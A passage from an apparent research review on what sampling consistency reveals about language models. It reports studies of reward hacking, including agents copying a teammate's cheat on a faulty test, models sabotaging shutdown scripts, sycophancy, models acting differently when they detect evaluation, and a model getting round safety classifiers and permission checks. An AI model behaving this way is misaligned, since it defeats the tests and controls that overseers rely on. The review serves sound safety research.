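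Greedy self-training served as a control. The model wrote one answer to each prompt, always taking the most probable token, and then trained on these answers without any scoring, filtering or revision.

| Fault | Runs in which greedy self-training reduced it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 80% | −0.8 |
| Reward hacking | 70% | −7.1 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | +1.2 |
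| Sycophancy | 30% | −0.7 |

For reward hacking and emergent misalignment, retraining a model on its own output without enforcing any agreement did about as well as most of the consistency methods. Much of the benefit of those methods therefore seems to come from the retraining itself.

The researchers interpret the sycophancy result differently. They infer that scoring and selection contribute to the increase, because greedy self-training left the average rate almost unchanged while the first five consistency methods raised it by about 4 points. This claim is weaker, and it fits poorly with the flat curves, which they also found for sycophancy. Only one of the five methods, multi-view consistency, differed significantly from the control (p = 0.042), and sycophancy fell in a similar minority of runs with and without selection. The control also used a different temperature from most of the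 methods.

Sycophancy also rose on average when a separately trained reward model picked the best answers. The average increase was only 1.5 points, but sycophancy fell in just 2 of 20 runs. This suggests that the increase is not specific to methods that rely on a model's agreement with itself.

### Two results that complicate the picture

The increase in sycophancy came mostly from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The first five methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but the average change in the instruction-tuned version was −0.2 points. Preference training seemed to protect the model against this effect, even though it can also make models more sycophantic. Reward hacking, by contrast, fell by about 15 points in both versions.

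Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the main result on sycophancy may not apply to the products they use. Developers who fine-tune a base model themselves have more reason to worry.

Harmful compliance also increased on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests used to test refusal. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more harmful help. The organisms averaged 0.003 before consistency training and 0.113 afterwards. Scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, including runs that reduced the planted fault. One passage in the paper's appendix describes higher scores as safer, but the benchmark measures harmful compliance. The low starting score is hard to interpret because a model that gives useless answers also scores near zero.

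### What decides the direction

Irpan and colleagues, who introduced ACT in 2025, found that consistency training reduces sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference in results to the starting models. Irpan's team used ordinary aligned models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly sound, so teaching them to give the same answers when the user states an opinion makes them harder to sway. Africa and Mani started with model organisms that were already sycophantic, and they say these models' answers to clean prompts often showed the same fault.

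Let $c$ be a model's misbehavior rate on the clean prompt and $w$ its rate when the misleading cue is present. In an idealized version of BCT, where training fully succeeds, $w$ becomes $c$, a change of $c - w$. A model that misbehaves 5% of the time on the clean prompt and 40% of the time with the cue improves by 35 percentage points on prompts with the cue. One that misbehaves 80% of the time on the clean prompt and 60% with the cue gets 20 points worse. If a model praises every business plan whatever the user says, the two rates are equal and training doesn't change them. All three models end up equally consistent across the two prompts.

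This explanation is plausible, but it does not fully account for Africa and Mani's example. The clean version of their math question does not include a user's answer to agree with, so it is not obvious how a reply could be sycophantic. The organisms may have learned other habits from their 20 examples that carried over to clean prompts.

BCT and ACT also depend on an outside judgment about which prompt is the clean one. If the developer swapped the two prompts, the same method would teach a model to answer every neutral question as if it were trying to please a user, and the two answers would match just as well.

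Majority voting has no clean prompt, so whether it improves or worsens the model depends on whether the model's favorite answers are mostly right and whether its errors have something in common. An outside check can stop training from rewarding wrong favorites. *JURY-RL* has the samples vote on an answer and rewards the majority only if that answer passes verification. He et al. tried a simpler check, in which the model judged its own solutions, on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression with a given value. These puzzles are hard to solve but easy to verify. The model's judgments became less accurate at first as training exploited their mistakes, but they then recovered, and accuracy on new puzzles kept improving. For an instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters, that accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

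## What does disagreement between samples show about a model's values?

Samples can disagree because a model is guessing, because it interprets a question in more than one way, because it has no preference between the options, or because training has left it without a settled character. The amount of disagreement does not show which cause is responsible. Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from it, with one group arguing that capable models increasingly fail in erratic ways and another finding that leading models hardly ever contradict themselves.

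### Erratic failures and steady ones

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know how very capable AI systems will fail. A system might steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might do something different and pointless each time. They took bias as the mark of steady pursuit and variance as the mark of erratic failure. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error over a set of questions $i$:

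$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means its errors have no systematic part. The score measures the makeup of the errors, not their number, so a model can make fewer mistakes than another and still score higher.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, sampling each question at least 30 times. The tasks were exam questions from GPQA and MMLU, software repairs from SWE-Bench, and questions about AI risk, including some about being disconnected. For the exam questions, they changed the worked examples in the prompt from sample to sample, so the variance on those questions partly reflects sensitivity to the prompt.

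Their firmest result is that error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. It rose on every task when they grouped questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Difficulty could explain this, since harder questions take longer, so they also compared samples of the same question. On GPQA and SWE-Bench, the samples with longer reasoning or more actions had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

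Even this comparison does not prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic. A long argument may reach more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model writes it. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, which lets them think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results for model size were mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, the trend was flat or upward, and noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which means the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

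The experiment with o4-mini's GPQA answers showed that averaging a model's answers reduces variance but not bias, so averaging also reduces error-incoherence. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again 30 times.

In a blog post about the work, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like "industrial accidents" than like an AI steadily pursuing goals it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

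Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the badly specified goals discussed earlier, which a model may pursue steadily because its developers trained it to. They believe their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind, so their experiments can't show how common such failures are. A model that perfectly achieves a badly chosen target makes no errors when the researchers measure error against that target. Hägele and colleagues conclude that badly specified goals deserve relatively more attention.

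Critics objected early to the word "incoherence", which the first version of the paper used without "error" before it. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, but it could still pursue goals contrary to people's interests. He also pointed out that the small models in the optimizer experiment missed the target because they lacked ability, so their failures aren't evidence about what a more capable model would aim for.

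A co-author of the paper replied that the term had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. Another, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, said the team had revised the blog post to make clear that the measure is separate from how often a model errs and from how consistent its successes are. He accepted that a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent, but he still defended the main inference because an erratic model's bad behavior is less likely to add up across many runs.

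### Why a better model can score as more incoherent

A further problem, which Graham and colleagues found when they re-measured the original data, lies in the arithmetic. In the experiments on model size, each sample was a single letter. Let $M$ be the modal share and $p_g$ the share of samples that give the right answer. Up to a common factor, the terms for one question are then approximately

$$\text{error} = 1 - p_g, \qquad \text{bias}^2 = M - p_g, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - M$$

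and error-incoherence is

$$\frac{1-M}{1-p_g}$$

When the most common answer is right, $M$ equals $p_g$ and the score is 1, no matter how rarely the model answers incorrectly. Graham and colleagues made up several sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original paper's code. The table also lists each set's answer entropy.

| Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence | Answer entropy (nats) |
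|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 1.10 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score, while one that repeats the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets a very low score. In a sense the measure is meant to do this, since one mistake in nine is not a systematic error. But the score hardly distinguishes the nearly reliable model in the top row from the one in the bottom row, which answers at random. If yes-or-no errors were simply split into bias and variance, the score would fall gradually as mistakes became more common, but here it stays near 1 until a wrong answer becomes the most common answer.

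Combining many questions into one score distorts the result further. The total score is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number that are wrong. A question that a model always gets wrong in the same way adds to the number of wrong samples but not to the number that differ.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always answered with the same wrong option | 4 | 0 |
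| Other questions | 6, each right 8 times in 10 | 10, each right 9 times in 10 |
| Wrong samples out of 100 | 52 | 10 |
| Samples that differ from the most common answer | 12 | 10 |
| Error-incoherence | 12/52 = 0.23 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

The larger model is more accurate and changes its answer less often, but its error-incoherence is more than four times as high. Learning the right answers to questions it used to get consistently wrong is enough to raise a model's error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with two other ways of splitting the error, but using those would not remove the distortion, because consistently wrong answers enlarge the total error under all three.

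Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data:

- Answer entropy.
- Self-disagreement, which is how often two samples of the same question differ.
- The share of samples that differ from the model's most common answer. (They call this the flip rate, but it equals one minus the modal share and is not the flip rate defined earlier, which counts prompts.)
- The lapse rate, which is how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right.

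On the fifth of MMLU questions that took the most reasoning, error-incoherence was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in two of three open model families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3). The other four measures were lower for the largest model in all three families, and the same was true on GPQA. Bigger models therefore give more consistent answers on these exams, and the apparent rise in incoherence comes mainly from dividing by a smaller number of errors.

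The re-measurement covers only model size, so it is not evidence against the link with longer reasoning. The distortion does not obviously explain that link either, since the longer and shorter samples for each question were about equally accurate.

### When a question has two readings

A model can also give conflicting answers because the prompt leaves something unspecified. Graham and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish asked reasoning models to work through a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script so they could keep working, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation.

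Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the prompt gave two instructions without ranking them. A model could not both finish the problems and accept an early shutdown. When they stated that complying with the shutdown took priority, most of the resistance disappeared. Graham and colleagues conclude that different samples had probably resolved the conflict in different ways, and that the resistance did not come from a stable goal.

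This explains why the answers vary, but it doesn't make all of them acceptable. If the standard is that a model must never disable a shutdown mechanism, each act of sabotage violates it, whatever the cause. Users often write unclear instructions, and a developer might reasonably want a model to choose the safer reading when in doubt, so the misbehavior rate under the original prompt is still worth knowing. But that rate measures how a model handles conflicting instructions. Testing whether the model values its own survival requires removing the conflict first.

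### When a model has no preference

The second innocent explanation, indifference, matters most in experiments that force a choice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models two possible states of the world and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders and fitted the choices with a Thurstonian model, a standard tool in psychology. It gives each outcome $x$ an average value, or utility, $\mu_x$, and some random variation with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

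$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have equal utility, the probability is one half and the answer entropy is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two options. If the utilities differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the probability is 76%. A model with perfectly orderly values would therefore still give scattered answers whenever it faced a near tie.

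In one set of questions, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between saving different numbers of people from different countries. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the lack of a neutral option had produced this ranking. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on a four-point scale, where every point favored one side, and on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

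On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favored some countries over others, much as in the original study. On the five-point scale it chose the neutral option in every comparison, so all 11 countries received identical scores. Khan and colleagues conclude that the model had largely constructed its preferences in response to the format of the question.

An answer of "No preference" doesn't show that GPT-4o values all lives equally, because a developer would train a model to give that answer. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny any preference if someone asked it outright. Its choices under pressure may reveal a bias that this answer hides. Or, as Graham and colleagues suggest, they may reflect only weak associations with country names, which determine the choice because nothing else does. Telling these explanations apart would require tasks in which the model acts on the supposed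 preference, such as allocating aid, without a question that draws attention to it.

Khan and colleagues also found that small changes in format changed how five leading models of the time answered survey questions on which countries differ. They reversed the order of the response options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. The shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models ran at temperature 0, so repeating one version of the survey would have produced little variation and missed most of these shifts.

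### A test that leaves fewer excuses

Graham and colleagues designed 175 questions so that ambiguity or indifference could not easily explain contradictory answers. Each question is short and clear, and either involves high stakes or has an obviously desirable answer. Models answer in their own words and can reason first, so they can respond that a question is unclear or that they have no preference. Giving that same response every time counts as consistent. The table lists the six categories of questions.

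| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes advice | 35 | Whether to drive after four beers |
| Clear-cut values | 30 | Whether it is all right to keep the cash from a lost wallet and mail the wallet back |
| AI safety | 30 | What the model would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control |
| Knowledge of its situation | 27 | Which tools it has access to |
| Delusion and sycophancy | 27 | Whether a nursing student really has a gift for healing by touch |
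| Introspection | 26 | Whether it has goals its developers didn't intend |

The researchers asked each of 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, every question 20 times. The average answer entropy was 0.06 nats, or about 1.06 equally common positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of questions. When judging whether a set of answers contained a single position, a second, much smaller judge model agreed with the main one on 92% of sets.

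The fine-tuned models were much less consistent. Graham and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-4.1 on narrow data, mostly following published recipes for misaligned model organisms. One learned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. Another learned to exploit the metric it was told to improve, and a third, called Wolf, learned harmless-looking facts that together match the biography of Adolf Hitler. The fine-tuned models' average entropy was 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher than the frontier models'. The insecure-code model averaged 0.89 nats, which is equivalent to splitting its answers evenly among about 2.4 positions.

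When the researchers asked the retrained model 20 times who it was, its answers split into five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. In one sample, the retrained model admitted to seeking power and wanting to discredit its developers. In another, it described nobler unintended goals, such as making the world a better place. Graham and colleagues think the excuses may come from the original model's tendency to be harmless, which the new training had not erased.

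Wolf, a model that earlier research presented as having taken on Hitler's persona, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. Wolf is better described as bringing up Hitler in all sorts of contexts than as consistently believing it is Hitler.

In this case, disagreement between samples did indicate a problem, and it provided information that the misbehavior rate does not. A model that gives a power-seeking answer half the time might have a stable outlook that it only sometimes reveals, or it might switch between largely unrelated characters. Researchers usually evaluate model organisms by how often they misbehave, which does not distinguish these cases, but checking whether the answers contradict one another can.

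Some of the inconsistency between samples may come from general damage to a model's abilities. The insecure-code and metric-exploiting models solved 78% and 74% of the GSM8K math problems, compared with 94% for GPT-4.1, and they were also the least coherent. But Wolf solved 95% and still often gave contradictory answers, so a model can be inconsistent without such damage.

Three attempts to make the fine-tuned models steadier had different results:

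| Change to the training data | Effect on coherence |
|---|---|
| Longer answers with reasoning | Entropy fell by 0.16 to 0.33 nats but stayed well above the frontier models' |
| A tone more like an ordinary assistant's | No clear effect |
| An equal number of harmless examples | Returned to the original model's level |

The researchers tried the harmless examples only on models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, and they ran few trials of each experiment. Still, the result suggests that much of the incoherence comes from training on a narrow range of data rather than from what the data teaches. A developer who taught a model something objectionable as part of a broad mixture of data might see no increase in disagreement between samples.

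These findings also matter for research that uses model organisms to predict how misaligned AI would behave, including Africa and Mani's work on consistency training. An organism with no stable character may respond to further training differently from a model that holds bad values steadily. Africa and Mani used other models and recipes, so we don't know whether their organisms contradict themselves as much.

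The frontier models' good scores also need careful interpretation. Graham and colleagues chose questions on which they thought a model should be consistent, and they acknowledge that developers train their models on much the same subjects. They designed the test to raise few false alarms, so it will miss milder inconsistencies. A low score means a model did not plainly contradict itself on these questions, and the researchers say it does not establish that the model is coherent.

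### Orderly preferences can be bad ones

Mazeika and colleagues used a more demanding test of coherence than comparing repeated answers to one question. They checked whether a model's choices between many pairs of outcomes were consistent with one another. They tested 23 models of different sizes on 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property.

One test measured how often a model's preferences formed cycles, in which it prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples contained one. Another test fitted a utility to every outcome and used these utilities to predict choices left out of the fit. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The utilities of gambles were also closer to the average utility of their possible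 results in larger models, as decision theory requires of a rational agent. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

None of these tests depends on whether the preferences are good. If every utility changed sign, the model would reverse all its choices, preferring disease to health and war to peace. Cycles would be just as rare, and the fitted utilities would predict the choices just as well.

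Some of the orderly preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found were objectionable. GPT-4o ranked lives by nationality and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers also asked models to compare possible futures, including some in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to futures that reversed their strong preferences. The paper calls this a decline in corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes to one's values, but adds that the result doesn't show current models resisting such changes.

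Other preferences improved with capability. For example, larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power through coercion. So as models became more coherent, some of their values got better and others got worse, and the coherence scores would not have shown which values had improved.

The evidence about nationality weakens when Khan and colleagues add a neutral option. The findings on self-interest and corrigibility come from the same forced-choice format, so they may be just as sensitive to that change. Even if all these examples fail, consistency is still a poor proxy for alignment, because the tests give the same score to a set of preferences and to its exact opposite.

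Mazeika and colleagues needed an outside standard to train toward when they tried to correct the models' preferences. They simulated a citizen assembly, with members based on US census data, and trained a model to match its preferences. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training data. People can disagree about whether a simulated assembly is the right standard.

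### Do the preferences really fit together?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that models' preferences are as coherent as they seem. Philosophers have long pointed out that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices. A harder test is whether the choices extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that prefers $A$ to $B$ should also prefer an improved version of $A$ to $B$.

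The researchers took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a "ladder" of seven versions, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. They kept 100 ladders after checking them, partly with another model. Each tested model then compared every version with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder. It made each comparison 20 times, with each option listed first in half of the trials.

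For one ladder and one outside statement, let $p_t$ be the share of trials in which the model chooses rung $t$. The curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7$$

On average, 59.5% of curves passed. Models could identify the better rung, choosing the higher one 97.3% of the time when comparing two directly. But many chose a lower rung over an outside statement more often than they chose a higher rung over the same statement. In a clear case, a model prefers rung 5 to rung 4, rung 4 to an outside statement, and that statement to rung 5. Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles to be rare, but they appear when the options include small improvements.

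The table shows the pass rates for models that the researchers tested with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Coherence did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both modes, and Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller and older, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning. Reasoning greatly helped all three GPT-5.4 models, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. The GPT-5.4 results are hard to reconcile with the view that long reasoning generally makes models more erratic. However, Hägele and colleagues measured the makeup of errors, while Ajayi and colleagues measured whether separate choices fit together.

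A single dip of one trial in 20 makes a curve fail the strict test. A more lenient measure, which finds the closest rising or falling curve, gave an average $R^2$ of 0.93 (1 is a perfect fit). For about 95% of ladders, a rung's position also helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. Models therefore do respond to improvements in the right direction overall. Mazeika and colleagues were right to find real structure, but it is looser than a single utility function would imply. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining failures may also come from neighboring rungs that a model can't easily tell apart.

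Ajayi and colleagues also argue that the failures reflect real moral disagreement in the training data, because they were most common in questions about religion and personal freedom. This evidence is weak because, after the checks, only one ladder concerned religion and three concerned personal freedom.

The strict test can also be too lenient. Its definition forbids only a fall, so a completely flat curve passes. A model that answers "A" to everything, whatever the options are, therefore gets a perfect score. Each rung comes first in half of the trials, so the model chooses it exactly half the time, and all seven values of $p_t$ are 0.5 on every curve.

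Flat curves may have helped Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate. Its average curves were notably flat, and it had the lowest share of curves with a statistically significant trend, at 58% with reasoning and 64% without. A flat curve can be sensible, for instance if saving lives outweighs even the best version of a minor benefit. But the pass rate alone doesn't show whether the model was using good judgment or was indifferent to the improvements.

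Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can trust an agent only if its values are both coherent and reasonable. They also propose using their tests as a reward for training more coherent agents. If a developer used only the strict monotonicity test, the model that always answers "A" would earn as much reward as one with well-ordered values. Majority-vote training similarly rewarded the model that answered 0 to every science question.

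## What can repeated sampling of one prompt never show?

Repeated sampling of one prompt can't show what a model does in other situations, however many samples an evaluator takes. It can also miss rare failures, and ruling these out takes far more samples than most tests use.

A model's behavior is described by $\pi(a \mid x)$, the probability that it takes each action $a$ in each situation $x$. Sampling one prompt $x_0$ many times estimates only $\pi(a \mid x_0)$. Two models can behave identically on $x_0$ and oppositely everywhere else, and no number of samples of $x_0$ would distinguish them. Many changes to a prompt, such as a change in the user's stated opinion, can reverse an answer that was consistent across samples.

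### A teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied what AI agents could see of one another's work. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong value the test expected.

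Agents in teams could also open a file of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, a program labeled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the 17 experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

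| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabeled cheat, with a teammate's warning | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

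An evaluator who tested only agents with honest teammates would have found them both consistent and well behaved. With 4% cheating, the answer entropy is 0.17 nats. With 94% cheating it is 0.23 nats, so the agents look almost as consistent after their behavior has reversed. (These figures pool several problems, and the average entropy per prompt can only be the same or lower.)

The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label works as permission, and that the teammate's code also shows agents how to cheat. Permission alone had a large effect. When agents with no teammates read an added sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

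Every OpenAI model tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in work by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted, so the percentages don't estimate how often models cheat in ordinary use.

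### The same choice within a different task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task in which a model made a choice. Five models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. They answered each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. The researchers repeated each question 20 times in each context.

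For Llama 3.3 70B, they also tested the effects of rewording the question and changing the temperature:

| What changed | Comparisons with a statistically significant shift |
|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

About 5% of comparisons would pass this test by chance, so the temperature had no clear effect. Someone who checked only repeats and rewordings could easily have concluded that the model had fixed preferences.

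In a second experiment, the models chose between pairs of 50 outcomes, and the researchers fitted utilities to the choices as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but finer comparisons did change. The rate at which models traded money for a human life typically differed by a factor of 1.89 between the highest and lowest contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

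The factor of 1.89 probably overstates the effect. It is the largest of five estimates divided by the smallest, and random error would push that ratio above 1 even if the task made no difference. A model writing a Reddit post may also be predicting what such a post would say, which is part of the task. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. But their results also count against treating the answer to the bare question as the model's "real" view, since all five models favored richer countries more under the bare question than on average across the five contexts.

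### Preferences that don't affect effort

A model's choices can also be consistent without affecting what it does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. For each model and topic, a single ranking of the outcomes was fitted to some of the choices, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of the rest.

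The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. In each prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome was near the top of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Three judge models compared the two entries without seeing the promises.

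| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| A plea to work hard | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from 50%. The others show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model.

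This is somewhat reassuring about the objectionable rankings that earlier studies found, but it applies equally to admirable rankings. It also covers only one way a preference might matter. A professional translator should do good work whatever the prize money will fund, so equal effort may be what the developers trained for. Zhou and Ackerman cite other work in which models' preferences did match their advice on donations and some of their refusals.

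*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models appeared to care more about a partner's payoff and the environment in tasks designed to measure preferences than in strategic games. Asking a model how it would behave may not help much either. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behavior better than its own did.

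### When the test itself is the context

If a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, its answers can be uniform throughout a test without indicating how it will behave in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a harmless example in which researchers trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) during evaluations but not in real use. Any number of samples from an evaluation would suggest that the model always adds them.

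Current models are good at telling tests from real conversations when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of transcripts of both. The models gave a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. The newest model did best in each of the three closed model families.

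*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, found a much sharper division. When asked to classify transcripts of its own behavior, GPT-5.2 labeled 98.9% to 100% of those from six groups of standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. Obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain much of the difference.

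These figures show that a model can recognize a test when asked, not that it does so unprompted or acts on it. Williams and colleagues therefore also looked for unprompted recognition in GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of samples from tests for scheming and 1.2% from tests for reward hacking, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The evidence that recognition matters for behavior is mixed:

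- Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals of recognizing a test. According to a passage quoted by thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased cooperation with misuse and had little effect on other tests.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior.
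- Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that the effect depends on what a model thinks the test is for. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning mentioned a test of its abilities than when it mentioned a test of its boundaries.
- Henselmans, Libert and Zwart found that two Claude models showed no sign of a fault on the published prompt designed to detect it, but did show it when the researchers paraphrased the scenario.

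The last result could have occurred without the model recognizing a test, since training may have fixed the behavior on that exact prompt. Either way, repeating the published prompt would have given a clean result every time.

*A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. Reading a model's written reasoning can't rule out such recognition, because the model may not mention it. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5's rates of this awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

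### How rare a failure can the samples miss?

Even within one situation, a clean set of samples leaves room for failures. Suppose a model fails with probability $q$ each time, independently. The chance that $n$ samples contain no failure is

$$(1-q)^n$$

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives

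$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 samples, the bound is 13.9%. For large $n$ it is close to $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. The table also shows what each bound would mean over a million uses, and how likely the samples are to miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses.

| Clean samples | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
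|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 | 99.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 | 99.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 | 97.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 | 74.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 100 | 5.0% |

A failure with a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring happens about 100 times on average in a million uses. Yet 300 samples would usually contain no failures, so the measured modal share would be 1 and the entropy would be zero. Larsen advised taking at least three samples per prompt to identify a model's usual decision, which is far easier than ruling out rare exceptions.

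Some real misbehavior is very rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use. This and similar misbehavior occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored.

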